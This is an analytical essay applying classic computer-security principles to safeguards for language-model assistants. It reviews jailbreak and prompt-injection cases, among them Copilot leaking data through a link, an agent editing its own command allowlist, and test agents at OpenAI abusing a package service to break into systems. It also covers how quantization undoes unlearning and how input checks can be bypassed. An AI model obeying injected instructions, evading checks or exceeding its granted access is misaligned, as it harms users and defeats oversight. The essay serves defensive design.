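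The object is harder to identify because a model's knowledge of explosives is stored in the same weights as everything else it learned. Saltzer and Schroeder's wall therefore has no distinct object to enclose. When the model itself declines a request, the program that acts as the guard also contains the knowledge being guarded.

*Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by guarding the release of the finished text. While the model writes, small classifiers check its activations for signs of harmful content. The software that runs the model holds back the whole answer until the check is complete, then sends either the answer or a fixed refusal. The design comes from Linux, where the core of the operating system consults a separate security module before it lets a program open a file.

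In this arrangement, a refusal is an access decision, with a requester, an object and a guard. The arrangement also lets the researchers test separately whether the software applies the policy correctly and whether the policy identifies harm. To test the software, they ran many requests at once on a data-centre processor. In 37,488 runs, no request's evidence affected the decision on another. When they removed the bookkeeping that ties evidence to its request, without changing the classifiers, the system released 878 answers it had previously refused.

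A test of recognition used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a standard set of harmful requests. The classifiers cut attack success from 39.4% to 3.3%, while false refusals on a set of harmless requests rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. The remaining attacks succeeded even though the software was applying the policy correctly.

A phone that handles one request at a time is unlikely to mix up its requests, but it still needs software that can withhold an answer, which refusal training does not provide. Zhang and colleagues say that training and prompts shape what a model tends to do but do not check what it does.

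### A rule without an exact definition

Premise 3 has the most support. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish syntactic constraints on text, such as a ban on the words in a given list, from semantic ones, such as a ban on instructions for illegal acts. They describe a filter for either kind as a function f. If P is the set of permissible texts, then for any text x,

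f(x) = x if x is in P, and otherwise f(x) = x′,

where x′ is some permissible text, such as "I am unable to answer". The formula is exact, but for a semantic constraint nobody can say exactly which texts belong to P.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, is a further obstacle when the text is a computer program, because it implies that no algorithm can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour is of a forbidden kind. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, since it assumes unlimited memory. They prove another result for outputs of limited length. If a model can disguise its answer by any reversible rewriting, and the user may know how to undo it, a filter that sees only the output cannot distinguish harmless text from disguised harmful text, so to be consistent it must permit everything or nothing.

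A small model that struggles to keep to a fixed output format probably can't do every such rewriting, so this proof describes it poorly. Both results also concern the worst case, so they give reason to doubt that a perfect filter can exist but don't estimate how often a filter will misclassify the requests it actually receives.

Glukhov and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to the sceptic's. Because judging meaning is unreliable, they want developers to treat harmful output as a security problem and control which users and sources of text can reach which tools and data. A developer can also make the rule exact by restricting what the model may produce. For example, if a home assistant can issue only commands from an approved list, its software can check each command without a definition of "harmful", though the restriction makes the assistant less useful.

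Saltzer and Schroeder did not have an exact specification either. They wrote that certifying a system requires a precise model of its protection goals, and that even attempts to model the well-documented military security system had produced "surprisingly complex formulations". They offered their principles because designers had no method for excluding flaws, so the lack of an exact specification does not by itself exempt a safeguard from those principles. In 1975, though, the difficulty was in stating the overall goal. Each individual check was exact, because a name either was on the list or was not, whereas with refusals the individual check is vague too.

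This vagueness adds to a testing problem that Saltzer and Schroeder had already noticed. They thought that testing sample cases gives almost no information about whether protection works, because protection is a negative requirement. Jailbreak tests consist of sample cases. An attack success rate of 40% is good evidence that a safeguard is weak, but a rate of zero shows only that the attacks someone tried failed.

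### A judge without a contract

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model inside an agent as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it, and supports this with an analysis of eleven real attacks. An agent's proper limits change with each task, and nobody can write them all down in advance, so a developer might ask a second language model to judge each action as it comes up. The paper calls such a judge an unpredictable, probabilistic reference monitor and finds it unsatisfactory.

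Cryptography also leaves an attacker some chance of success, but its designers can state how small that chance is, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they believe. A language model used as a judge comes with no such estimate. No formal specification defines which actions it should allow after which earlier events, so no one can prove it correct.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, a longer report by the same researchers, gives the example of a monitor that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, which leaves the other 1% for an attacker to exploit. Even the 99% depends on which requests arrive. A rate measured on ordinary requests is a poor guide to how the monitor will handle requests written to deceive it, and an attacker who can keep trying will send those. The report makes the same point about training a model never to do something,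 which gives only a statistical guarantee that varies with the input and its context.

Making the judge consistent does not solve this, because a judge that always gives the same answer to the same request can still be wrong every time. Zhang and colleagues submitted identical requests in pairs, and in 0.8% to 6.3% of the pairs the two copies received different decisions. The differences came from the processor's arithmetic, which varies slightly with what else the processor is computing at the time. In a slower mode that removes this effect, all 5,964 pairs matched.

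*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that models should interpret and plan while a separate mechanism authorises each protected action. It considers the objection that robust models are enough, since better models and model-based defences can stop a large share of attacks, while controls in the surrounding system take engineering work and can make an agent slower or less useful. The paper replies that natural-language instructions are ambiguous, so a model's reading of them is an unreliable basis for authorisation. A model may also behave differently from one run to the next, and even a perfectly repeatable one can take a prohibited action when an attacker alters its input. A guard model helps, but attackers can get past a model and its guard together.

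This reply is convincing for actions. The phone's software can ask the owner to confirm any message to an unknown number, regardless of how the model has interpreted a stranger's text. Some ambiguity remains because someone still has to turn the owner's wishes into rules, and the paper acknowledges that checking this translation automatically is itself probabilistic. But a written rule stays the same from one request to the next, and a reviewer can find its faults before an attacker does.

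The reply is weaker for forbidden text. When the owner asks how to make explosives, there is no action to intercept, and any check that leaves the assistant free to discuss other subjects has to judge what the answer means. The paper says that formal policy languages cannot express terms such as "harmful" and "sensitive". A probabilistic judge may therefore be the best guard available against jailbreaks, but a developer should not present the judge's decisions as guarantees.

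### Whether a safety reminder is protection

Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of protection excludes features that are useful only for preventing mistakes. Many widely used systems of 1975, such as IBM's Disk Operating System, could not stop a determined user from accessing any of the information they stored. These systems often had enough safeguards against accidents that any breach was probably deliberate, but Saltzer and Schroeder thought it would be wrong to claim that the systems provided any security.

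A safety reminder in a prompt looks much like a feature that only prevents mistakes. It adds a sentence to the same text that contains the attacker's words, but puts no barrier between the user and the answer. Yet reminders stopped many deliberate attacks on some models with good refusal training, so they can do more than prevent mistakes. A fixed set of attacks cannot show how a determined user would fare after learning what the reminder says.

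A determined attacker can also guess a short password, and Saltzer and Schroeder still counted passwords as a security technique. But a designer can calculate how many guesses an attacker may need, while nobody can calculate how many rewordings will defeat a reminder. Until someone can, a reminder belongs with the mistake-prevention features, and so does refusal behaviour that has no other safeguard behind it. Both are worth having, because most people who use a phone assistant are not attacking it. But a developer should not rely on either when deciding which data and tools the assistant can safely have.

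### From the wording to the reason

The sceptic's argument still depends on the unstated premise that a principle applies only to the mechanisms Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, and their own examples count against it. They illustrate separation of privilege with bank safe-deposit boxes and with a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command, and least privilege with the military rule of "need-to-know". They also describe economy of mechanism as a principle for any aspect of a system. Smith observes that the original wording of fail-safe defaults suits safety and control systems as well as access control. A safe-deposit box has no file permissions, but separation of privilege applies to it because one dishonest key-holder should not be able to open it alone, and a principle can also apply to other mechanisms where the reason behind it holds.

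Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid (2024), in *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030*, describe how Gutmann adapted the principles between 1995 and 2002 to the design of cryptographic programming interfaces. Their own experiment shows how the principles' wording can mislead. They asked ChatGPT to assess its password-storage code against the principles, and it replied that the code achieved complete mediation because all the functions went through one library. But complete mediation means checking authority at every access, and sending every call through one library does not check authority.

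*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) maps all ten principles onto machine learning, including the two that Saltzer and Schroeder doubted. Martín Abadi's 2017 analysis, which used the principles to examine two methods of training models on private data, inspired the work.

Some of the examples match the principles only loosely. Papernot's main example of separation of privilege is federated learning, in which many devices each compute changes to a shared model from their own data and send only those changes to be combined. No single breach then exposes everyone's data, which fits the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave for the principle in 1975. But the data on each device still has only one layer of protection, because a thief who breaks into the device can take all of it.

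Papernot found it hardest to say what a secure model should do. Privacy research had an exact answer in differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can influence a result. A training procedure M meets the standard if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in a single record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, including someone's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. This guarantee is probabilistic but exact, and it holds even against attacks that nobody has yet invented. A language model acting as a judge has no such guarantee. Papernot knew of no comparable definition for a model's security and could describe the requirement only informally, as doing the intended task correctly and doing nothing else.

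Valid inputs were also hard to define. A model that sorts insurance applicants into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes and low risk has to choose one of the three even when the medical record shows only that the applicant is short-sighted. A language model has the same difficulty on a larger scale because it accepts any text.

Papernot also thought a reference monitor would be difficult to build for a service that barely checks who its users are, such as a search engine. Papernot's alternative, admission control, runs the model in isolation and then decides whether the user may see the result. Zhang and colleagues' release of held-back answers closely resembles this. Papernot warned against basing the admission decision on the model's own confidence, because an attacker can manipulate it.

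Economy of mechanism and compromise recording were also difficult to apply. Many security problems come from the basic methods of machine learning, so adding a small component may not fix them. A useful record of attacks would have to separate an attacker's exploratory queries from ordinary use, and Papernot saw no clear way to do that.

### Three places to test a principle

These difficulties suggest checking separately whether Saltzer and Schroeder's reason for each principle applies to the surrounding system, the guard model and the model's refusal behaviour. The reason applies if the circumstances they described are present and following the principle would prevent the harm they had in mind. The answers may differ among the three. The reason also has to stay as specific as they made it, because a principle reduced to "be careful" would apply everywhere without helping anyone decide what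 to do.

Psychological acceptability illustrates the test. The principle exists because people make errors when they have to translate their goals into unfamiliar settings. Saltzer and Schroeder also complained that users of existing systems had trouble checking that they had requested the right thing.

The reason holds in the surrounding system much as it did in 1975. The phone's owner may want to keep strangers from learning who is in the contact list, but the phone offers only a switch that allows or denies the assistant access to contacts. The owner has to translate that goal into a switch setting and may get it wrong.

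The reason also applies to the guard model. People will not routinely use a guard that blocks harmless work, as app developers complained Apple's did.

A developer can write a system prompt in plain English, with almost no translation, so the principle's wording favours refusal behaviour over the other two safeguards. But the developer can find out whether the model applies the instruction as intended only by testing examples. The purpose of an easy interface was to help people apply protection correctly, and an instruction with unpredictable effects does not achieve that. Under this principle, Papernot suggests having models explain why they accept or reject an input. An accurate explanation would help the developer find instructions that the model is not applying as intended.

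## Least privilege for tools, data and knowledge

Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for least privilege was that it limits the damage from an error, and this applies whatever causes the error. Whether a program has a bug or a language model follows instructions in a stranger's message, the harm is limited to what the program or model was able to do.

What a model can do depends on three things: its permission to act (for example, to send a message), its access to data (such as the contact list), and its knowledge (whatever chemistry or virology it learned in training). The surrounding system does the sending and fetching, so it can grant or withhold permissions and access, but the knowledge is already in the model's weights.

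To apply least privilege, the surrounding system has to withhold the send function while the model writes a summary, so that any call to it fails. A system prompt that tells the model not to send anything only makes such a call less likely, because the model still has permission to send.

### A summary and a reply

To summarise this morning's messages, the phone assistant needs to read them and display text. It does not need the contact list, older threads, the internet or the ability to send. Even its right to display text should be limited, because a link can carry private data out of the phone when the owner taps it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes such a case in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A user asked for a summary of a message containing a hidden instruction, and Copilot searched for private information and put it into a harmless-looking link. The assistant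 should therefore show the summary as plain text.

To reply to a message, an assistant needs access to the thread and permission to send one message to the person in it. If the owner reads the draft and taps "send", the assistant doesn't need permission to send.

Suppose a stranger's message contains a hidden instruction and the model obeys it:

| Task | Rights the task needs | Worst result with all the assistant's rights | Worst result with only these rights |
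|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise this morning's messages | Read those messages; show plain text | The contact list and old messages go to the stranger, and other messages go out in the owner's name | A false summary |
| Reply to the stranger | Read that thread; send one message to its sender | The same | A bad reply to the stranger, who has already seen the thread |

The model is equally easy to fool in both right-hand columns, so its refusal rate does not measure the difference between them. A false summary can still do harm, for instance if it contains an instruction to call a fraudster's number. Least privilege cannot prevent that, because the model must be able to show the owner a summary to do its job.

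The restriction also fails if the assistant writes the reply in the same conversation as the summary. The model's input then contains all of this morning's messages, and a reply to one sender could quote another. The surrounding system has to count the model's input as part of the model's access rights and write the reply in a new conversation that contains only the thread being answered.

### Keeping a stranger's words away from the tools

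*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* proposes AgentSandbox, a design that uses a new temporary agent for each task. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile and memory and has no direct contact with outside services. A data minimiser selects the personal data the task needs and passes it to the temporary agent, which communicates with outside services through a firewall. The firewall checks every message in either direction against a fixed format and rules. A filter then inspects the result before it reaches the persistent agent, and the system deletes the temporary agent. If a dishonest hotel service asks for the user's social security number, the temporary agent cannot supply it because it never received it.

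The paper tests the design on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel and office work, with hostile instructions planted in the results that tools return. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the results were:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 83.8% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 27.3% | 85.8% |
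| Choose the necessary tools in advance | 8.9% | 71.2% |
| AgentSandbox | 4.3% | 82.0% |

(The paper's text puts the undefended attack success rate at 58.84%, but that is the average share of tasks completed under attack.)

Choosing the tools in advance is the simplest form of least privilege, and it did far better than repeating the request, which resembles a reminder. But it also lowered task completion by about 13 points, presumably because some tasks turned out to need a tool that the selection had left out. AgentSandbox lowered it by less than 2 points.

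In one banking task, a user asked how much they had spent in March, and a note in the transaction history contained an instruction to send money. The undefended agent paid $50. With AgentSandbox, the agent also attempted the payment, but the least-privilege policy for this task did not permit the payment tool, so the attempt failed and the agent went back to adding up the spending.

However, AgentSandbox relies on a language model to set the policy. The data minimiser is prompted to enforce least privilege, and it can misjudge what a task needs. It must also see the data that it withholds from the temporary agent. Least privilege applies to such guards too, so a guard model that reads private data should only be able to return a decision. The main test used one kind of attack, which nobody had adapted to AgentSandbox, and the paper gives no figures for the extra time or computation.

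The design in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) also has two agents. It relies on where a text came from, which software can track without judging what the text means. The owner might say, for example, "Send Ana the meeting time from Tom's message."

1. The trusted agent, which has all the owner's rights, reads the request and fetches Tom's message. The software gives it only a label, such as #DATA0, in place of Tom's words.
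2. The trusted agent asks an untrusted agent to find the time in #DATA0. The untrusted agent reads the words themselves, but it cannot send anything or open the owner's private data.
3. The answer comes back under another label, #DATA1.
4. The trusted agent asks to send #DATA1 to Ana, and the software replaces the label with the text.
5. Because the untrusted agent has no right to send messages, the software first shows the owner the text and its source and asks for approval.

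An instruction hidden in Tom's message can therefore corrupt the "time" but cannot change the recipient or open the contact list. The two agents can be the same model run twice, because permissions are set for each run, not for the weights. This is useful on a phone, which has little memory for a second model.

Kim and colleagues tested the design with four commercial models from 2024, using AgentDojo and file tasks that they adapted to resemble a phone. In the file tasks, a hostile app could write to storage shared by all apps but not read the owner's private files, and it tried to reach them through the assistant. Without the defence, attacks succeeded on 39% to 81% of the AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model, and on 95% to 100% of the file tasks. With the defence, no attacks succeeded on either set of tasks.

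Kim and colleagues reported no successful attacks, but they counted an attack as a failure whenever the software warned the user, because the user might then refuse. The result shows that no attack succeeded without a warning. They acknowledge that a user who approves warnings out of habit would still let some attacks through.

The protection is also expensive:

| Measure | AgentDojo, undefended | AgentDojo, defended | File tasks, undefended | File tasks, defended |
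|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 81% | 62% | 89% | 68% |
| Time per task | 5.5 s | 8.9 s | 3.2 s | 9.9 s |
| Tokens per task | 5,731 | 10,923 | 3,308 | 11,709 |
| Warnings per task | 0 | 1.49 | 0 | 1.05 |

Most of the lost tasks failed because the trusted agent mishandled the labels. Of the failures Kim and colleagues examined, 55% involved an invalid use of a label and another 21% involved a badly formed question to the untrusted agent. These were large models running on servers. A 3-billion-parameter model, which may already struggle to follow a fixed output format, would probably fail more often. Kim and colleagues suggest that training a model to use the labels would help.

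The warnings would be a nuisance for the phone's most common job, summarizing other people's messages. By default, the software warns the owner whenever untrusted text appears in the final answer, and these summaries are almost entirely untrusted text. The owner can choose to always trust a source, but the software then gives that source's words directly to the trusted agent, so a thief who took over a friend's account could reach the agent too. A phone maker would do better to show plain-text summaries without a warning, accept that some may be false, and keep the warnings for sending.

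### Eleven attacks on commercial agents

Real attacks give some idea of how often excessive rights are to blame. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sorts its eleven cases by the security principle each one violated, and a case can count under several principles:

| Principle | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow: private data must not reach untrusted places | 11 | Copilot put private data into a link |
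| Least privilege | 6 | The coding agent Devin could make any network port public, including one that exposed all its files |
| Complete mediation | 3 | DeepSeek's chat service processed encoded content that its input filters had missed |
| Tamper resistance: an attacker must not be able to alter the protection | 2 | The coding agent Amp could edit the file that listed which commands it could run unasked |
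| Allowance for human error | 2 | A web page led an agent into running commands, much as a fraudster might lead a person |

The sorting involves some judgement. The paper's text lists least privilege among the causes of an attack on ChatGPT's memory feature, but its table leaves that box empty, so the count could equally be seven.

The eleven attacks were on products such as Copilot, Devin, ChatGPT and Cursor, not on small models on phones. Eleven selected cases also cannot show how common each failure is, but they do show that excessive rights are unsafe even with a more capable model. Limiting which ports Devin could open would have reduced the damage whatever model it ran on.

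Information flow appears in all eleven, which suggests a limit to least privilege. An agent may need private data for its task and then send it to the wrong place. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* gives the example of a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload a program. Least privilege allows the agent to have the key but doesn't stop the agent from sending it elsewhere.

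Saltzer and Schroeder called this problem "putting strings on information". A tax adviser has to see a client's income but should not pass it to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Few computer systems in 1975 attempted such control. One of them, ADEPT, gave every output file the highest secrecy label of any file used to produce it. Researchers on agents can do little better today. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input affected its output, so they have to assume that the output carries the labels of everything the model read. Once the phone assistant has read a private thread and a stranger's message together, anything it writes counts as both private and untrusted. The labels stay useful only if the surrounding system keeps the two texts in separate runs, as least privilege also recommends.

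Amp's settings file raises another old difficulty, which is that an access list may not show everyone who can gain access. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a user called O'Hara, who may not be on a file's access list but may be able to change the list, or change who can change it. A right can also allow more than its name suggests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident at OpenAI in which agents under test had access to a service for downloading software packages. They got the service to make other internet requests for them, and went on to break into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

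The same problem arises on the phone at a smaller scale. Suppose the surrounding system asks for confirmation only before a message goes to an unknown number. If the assistant can add contacts, a hidden instruction can make it save the stranger's number first, so that the message no longer needs confirmation. The developer therefore has to treat permission to edit contacts as including permission to bypass the confirmation.

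### Rights for a task that changes

The summary and the reply were easy because each task was known in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* argues that agents generally lack this advantage. An Android app usually does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check that list against the code. An agent has no fixed program to inspect. Its task comes from a user, who describes it in ordinary language and may know nothing about security.

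In the report's example, a programmer tells an agent to comment on issue 745, an entry in a project's list of problems on the website GitLab. The agent needs permission only to open that page and write in its comment box. The programmer then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs to write, but it has to read comments that anyone may have posted. The system could erase the agent's context and work out its rights afresh, which is secure but loses whatever the agent has learned. Or it could keep the context and adjust the rights, but untrusted text in the agent's input might influence the adjustment.

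In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder called the need to change authorisations during use a severe complication, and thought provisions for change were at least as important as the rules themselves. In the systems they described, programs requested these changes in a fixed form, whereas an agent's user may just say something new.

After the morning summary, the phone's owner might say, "Tell her I'll be late." The assistant needs the messages it has just read to work out who "her" is, but if it keeps them, a stranger's text could steer the reply to the wrong person. The interface can avoid this choice by having the owner tap the message they want to answer. The tap identifies the thread, so the surrounding system can grant rights to that thread alone without relying on a model's guess. This works for replies, but a request such as "sort out dinner on Friday" doesn't identify anything the owner could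 confirm with a tap.

Small models may ease the difficulty if developers give them narrow jobs. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* describes agents by seven features, including who defines the sequence of steps, which tools are available and how much sensitive data the agent can reach. More flexibility in any of these generally gives an attacker more opportunities. A summary button with a fixed sequence of steps and no tools is near the safe end on most of these features. Its developer knows the task before the phone is sold and can list the rights it needs, as an Android developer can.

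The benefit comes from the narrow job, though, not the size of the model. A large model behind the same button would need the same rights. Smallness helps indirectly, because developers have a reason to hard-code the steps when a model plans badly. A phone maker could build a dozen narrow features on one 3-billion-parameter model and give each its own rights. But a narrow feature still reads text from anyone who sends a message, and the advantage shrinks as phone makers add assistants that take open-ended commands.

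### Knowledge that no permission controls

Restricting a phone assistant's permissions does not help when the phone's owner asks it how to make explosives. The assistant needs only permission to show text on the screen to answer, and it needs that permission for every other job, so the jailbreak works just as well with all other permissions switched off.

Saltzer and Schroeder's reason for least privilege, limiting damage, is still a reason to prefer a model that knows less. A model that summarises messages does not need to know about explosives, and without that knowledge it would do less damage when its refusals failed. But knowledge is not a privilege in their sense, because no system grants it for one task and withdraws it for the next. The military "need-to-know" rule, which they give as an example, has the same limit because it cannot make people forget what they have already learned.

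Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model by adjusting its weights, while keeping the rest. It costs much less than training a new model, but it often fails when the model is quantized to run on a phone. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites an earlier finding that quantization to 4 bits can bring back up to 83% of the removed knowledge. In the paper's own tests, some of the knowledge returned with every method that used ordinary training steps, though the increases were small, at 0.06 to 0.07 on its measure.

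The cause is rounding. Unlearning tends to change each weight only slightly. Suppose it moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, and the nearest values available at 4 bits are 0.3 and 0.4. Both numbers round to 0.3, so the quantized model has the same weight as it would without unlearning. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls quantization one of the easiest attacks on unlearning because it needs no clever prompts or further training. On a phone, this can happen without an attacker because the developer quantizes the model to make it fit.

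One remedy is to make fewer but larger changes. If unlearning changes each of d weights by an amount δ, the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squares, is δ√d. *Forgetting That Sticks* proposes to concentrate a change of the same overall size in the k weights that matter most for the unwanted knowledge. Each then moves by

δ × √(d/k).

When k is 1% of the weights, each of those weights moves ten times as far, so it is more likely to round to a different value. This depends on finding the right weights.

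*KUDA* (2026) reports an unlearning method whose effect largely survives 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, although the 4-bit models became somewhat less useful in general. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* also held up fairly well, but one measure of the model's remaining knowledge of news articles it should have forgotten rose by 9 points, to 28.8. Unlearning can therefore survive quantization, but a developer has to test the 4-bit model to know whether it has.

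Further training can undo unlearning too, even when it is unrelated to the removed subject. In *DurableUn* (2026), 50 training steps on 200 general examples raised one unlearned model's score on the "forgotten" material from 0.028 to 0.436. With two other unlearning methods, the score rose to 0.113 and 0.222. With the paper's own method, it fell to zero, but that method seems to have removed far more than its target. At the same setting, the model scored only 0.045 on the material it was supposed to keep, about as low as on the material to be forgotten.

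Filtering the training data keeps the knowledge out from the start, so there is no later correction for rounding to erase. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. Their stronger filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. In the last stage of training, a gentler version used a trained classifier to restore the harmless documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

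The filtered models scored no better than chance on biology questions when the possible answers were not listed, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not measurably drop. The questions cover knowledge that experts consider a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so the test does not measure whether the models could help someone build a weapon.

The filtered models still resisted acquiring the knowledge when O'Brien and colleagues retrained them on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material, but did not affect the filtered models. How well filtering protects against someone who has copied the weights depends on that person's resources.

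*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes beyond filtering by adding training steps that deliberately make the model worse at predicting medical text, its test subject. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Rathi and Radford, who trained language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering the pretraining data reduced the unwanted ability more in the larger ones. A model small enough for a phone has less of that ability to begin with, but its developer should not expect the full benefit that O'Brien and colleagues saw at 6.9 billion parameters.

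Filtering is also less precise than a permission. The surrounding system can grant access to a thread for one reply and then withdraw it, but a filter fixes what the model knows for as long as the phone uses it. An owner who needs help with chemistry homework gets the same model as one with bad intentions. Many harmful requests also need no special knowledge. A model that can write a friendly message from a bank can write a fraudulent one, and no filter could remove the second ability without removing the first.

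Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using what it reads. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood retraining followed by a supplied passage. A phone assistant with web search could look up what its training left out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this adds little danger, because a person could run the same search without the assistant.

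They also see a use for it, since a company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and open it only to users it trusts. The company could then grant and withdraw access to that knowledge as it does with any other data. If the model runs on a phone, the company could still refuse to open its database, but the phone's owner could paste in the same material from elsewhere.

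## Complete mediation of requests, answers and actions

Even under least privilege, the phone assistant needs permission to show text, and some tasks also need permission to send. Complete mediation is the principle that every access must be checked, including each use of these remaining permissions. It applies at three points on the phone: when a request reaches the model, before an answer appears on the screen, and before a tool call runs.

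### Two kinds of completeness

"Complete" can mean that every request is checked, or that the check detects every harmful request. The difference hardly matters for a file with a list of authorised users, because nobody else can open the file if the list is correct and is checked every time. But a guard that classifies requests by their meaning can check every request and still misclassify some of them.

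Such a guard stops a harmful request only if the software shows it the request, the guard recognises the harm, and the software acts on the verdict. The share of harmful requests it stops is therefore

c × r × e,

where c is the share that reaches the guard, r is the share of those that the guard recognises, and e is the share of the resulting rejections that the software enforces. Ordinary software can make c and e equal to 1. A programmer can send every request through one function, and a reviewer can confirm that the program has no other route. Nobody can show that r equals 1 for a trained classifier, because there is no exact definition of harm to compare it with.

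Exact rules can be wrong too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the coding agent Claude Code, which asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown addresses. Its developers had mistakenly let one network command, ping, run without approval, and a hidden instruction caused the agent to leak secret keys through it. A programmer can fix this fault by correcting one entry in a list, but can't fix a classifier's mistake by correcting a single line.

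### Why a reminder is not mediation

When a safety reminder is the only defense, the software shows whatever answer the model generates. Only the model can apply the reminder, and it does so in the same run that processes the attacker's text, so a jailbreak that gets the model to answer has also bypassed the reminder. This arrangement doesn't provide a reference monitor, which must be beyond the control of the program it checks, because the model is checking itself.

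*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes no assumption about how the model behaves, and calls for security that holds even if the model has a hidden backdoor. This suggests testing each defence by imagining that someone replaces the assistant's model with one that always obeys the attacker. The reminder would then stop nothing, and the original model's refusal training would be gone. But filters would still check every request and every answer, and a confirmation button would still appear before a message goes out. The model cannot bypass the filters, although they may misclassify what they check.

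A second run of the same model can also partly pass this test if the software holds back the answer until the second run has checked it. The second run may make the same mistakes as the first, but the first run cannot prevent the check.

### Four decisions around a small model

Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, built checks of this kind around the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Their software makes up to four decisions about a request and records the reason for each:

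1. **Admission.** An input check looks for patterns typical of harmless questions and admits any request that matches one. It rejects any other request that matches a forbidden pattern or that Prompt Guard 2, Meta's classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injections, marks as hostile.
2. **Routing.** A classifier compares the request with examples of different intents and chooses how to handle it. If the request suggests a risk of self-harm, for instance, the software tells the model so.
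3. **Evidence.** If the request needs facts, the software searches a collection of documents. It gives the model the passages it finds only if they match the request closely enough.
4. **Release.** An output check screens the finished answer for harmful content. It also has the model write several alternative answers to see whether they agree, and asks it whether any retrieved passages support the answer. The software then releases the answer or replaces it with a safe one.

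The order of the checks at admission creates a weakness. A match with a harmless pattern overrides the classifier, so an attacker who learned the patterns could word a harmful request to fit one. Only the output check and the model's own refusal could then stop the attack. The input check also admits anything that triggers none of its rules, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default.

Zhou and colleagues submitted 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with different checks removed:

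| Configuration | Attack success rate | Successful attacks | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four stages | 0.25% | 1 | 0.3 s |
| No output check | 0.25% | 1 | 0.3 s |
| No input check | 6.75% | 27 | 4.0 s |
| Neither check | 16.5% | 66 | 2.4 s |
| Model alone | 15.75% | 63 | 2.5 s |

Without the input check, the output check reduced successful attacks from 66 to 27. It appears useless in the second row because the input check had left almost nothing for it to catch. The input check also saves time because the model doesn't process requests that the software has rejected.

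The system did worse on the researchers' own collection of 600 cases, some of which they had rewritten to hide the user's intent. It mishandled 45 of the 240 harmful or adversarial requests (19%) and 36 of the 120 cases that tested whether an answer was safe to release (30%). Many of the latter required a judgement about values, such as how to treat a comparison between ethnic or religious groups. The cases took the same route through the software as in the HarmBench test, so the difference in results comes from what the checks detected.

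Another experiment isolated the effect of enforcement, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts with the two factual-accuracy output checks turned off. In one condition, a rejection by the input check ended the request. In the other, the input check made the same judgements, but the software only recorded the rejections and let the requests continue. In the formula, this changes e for the input check from 1 to 0. The share of harmful requests that the system intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%. The remaining interceptions presumably came from the output checks that were still on.

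The other 46% of requests did not all produce harmful answers. In a separate test, the bare model declined 69% of the same harmful prompts, so it probably refused many of the requests that the checks let through. Still, the experiment is a warning to developers who run a guard in a trial mode that only writes to a log, which may help someone investigate an attack but does not stop it.

A check also needs the facts its decision depends on. When Zhou and colleagues gave the retrieved passages to the model but not to the release check, the share of correct release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. Most of the new errors were good answers that the check blocked because it no longer had the passages that supported them.

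None of these tests was adaptive. The closest used 107 prompts that the researchers wrote by hand to evade the checks, with altered spelling, jailbreak framings and translations into other languages. The system blocked 104 of them. The researchers do not report anyone revising a prompt after it failed, though a phone's owner could do so repeatedly. They call the test a diagnostic and do not claim that it guarantees coverage.

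### Who is asking

Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a foolproof way to identify the source of a request, and ordinary hardware can provide one. In their first example, a simple computer's processor has a bit that is on while the supervisor program runs and off while a user's program runs, so the hardware can always identify which kind of program is making a request. To identify a person, the system needs authentication, which means verifying who is making the request, for instance with a password.

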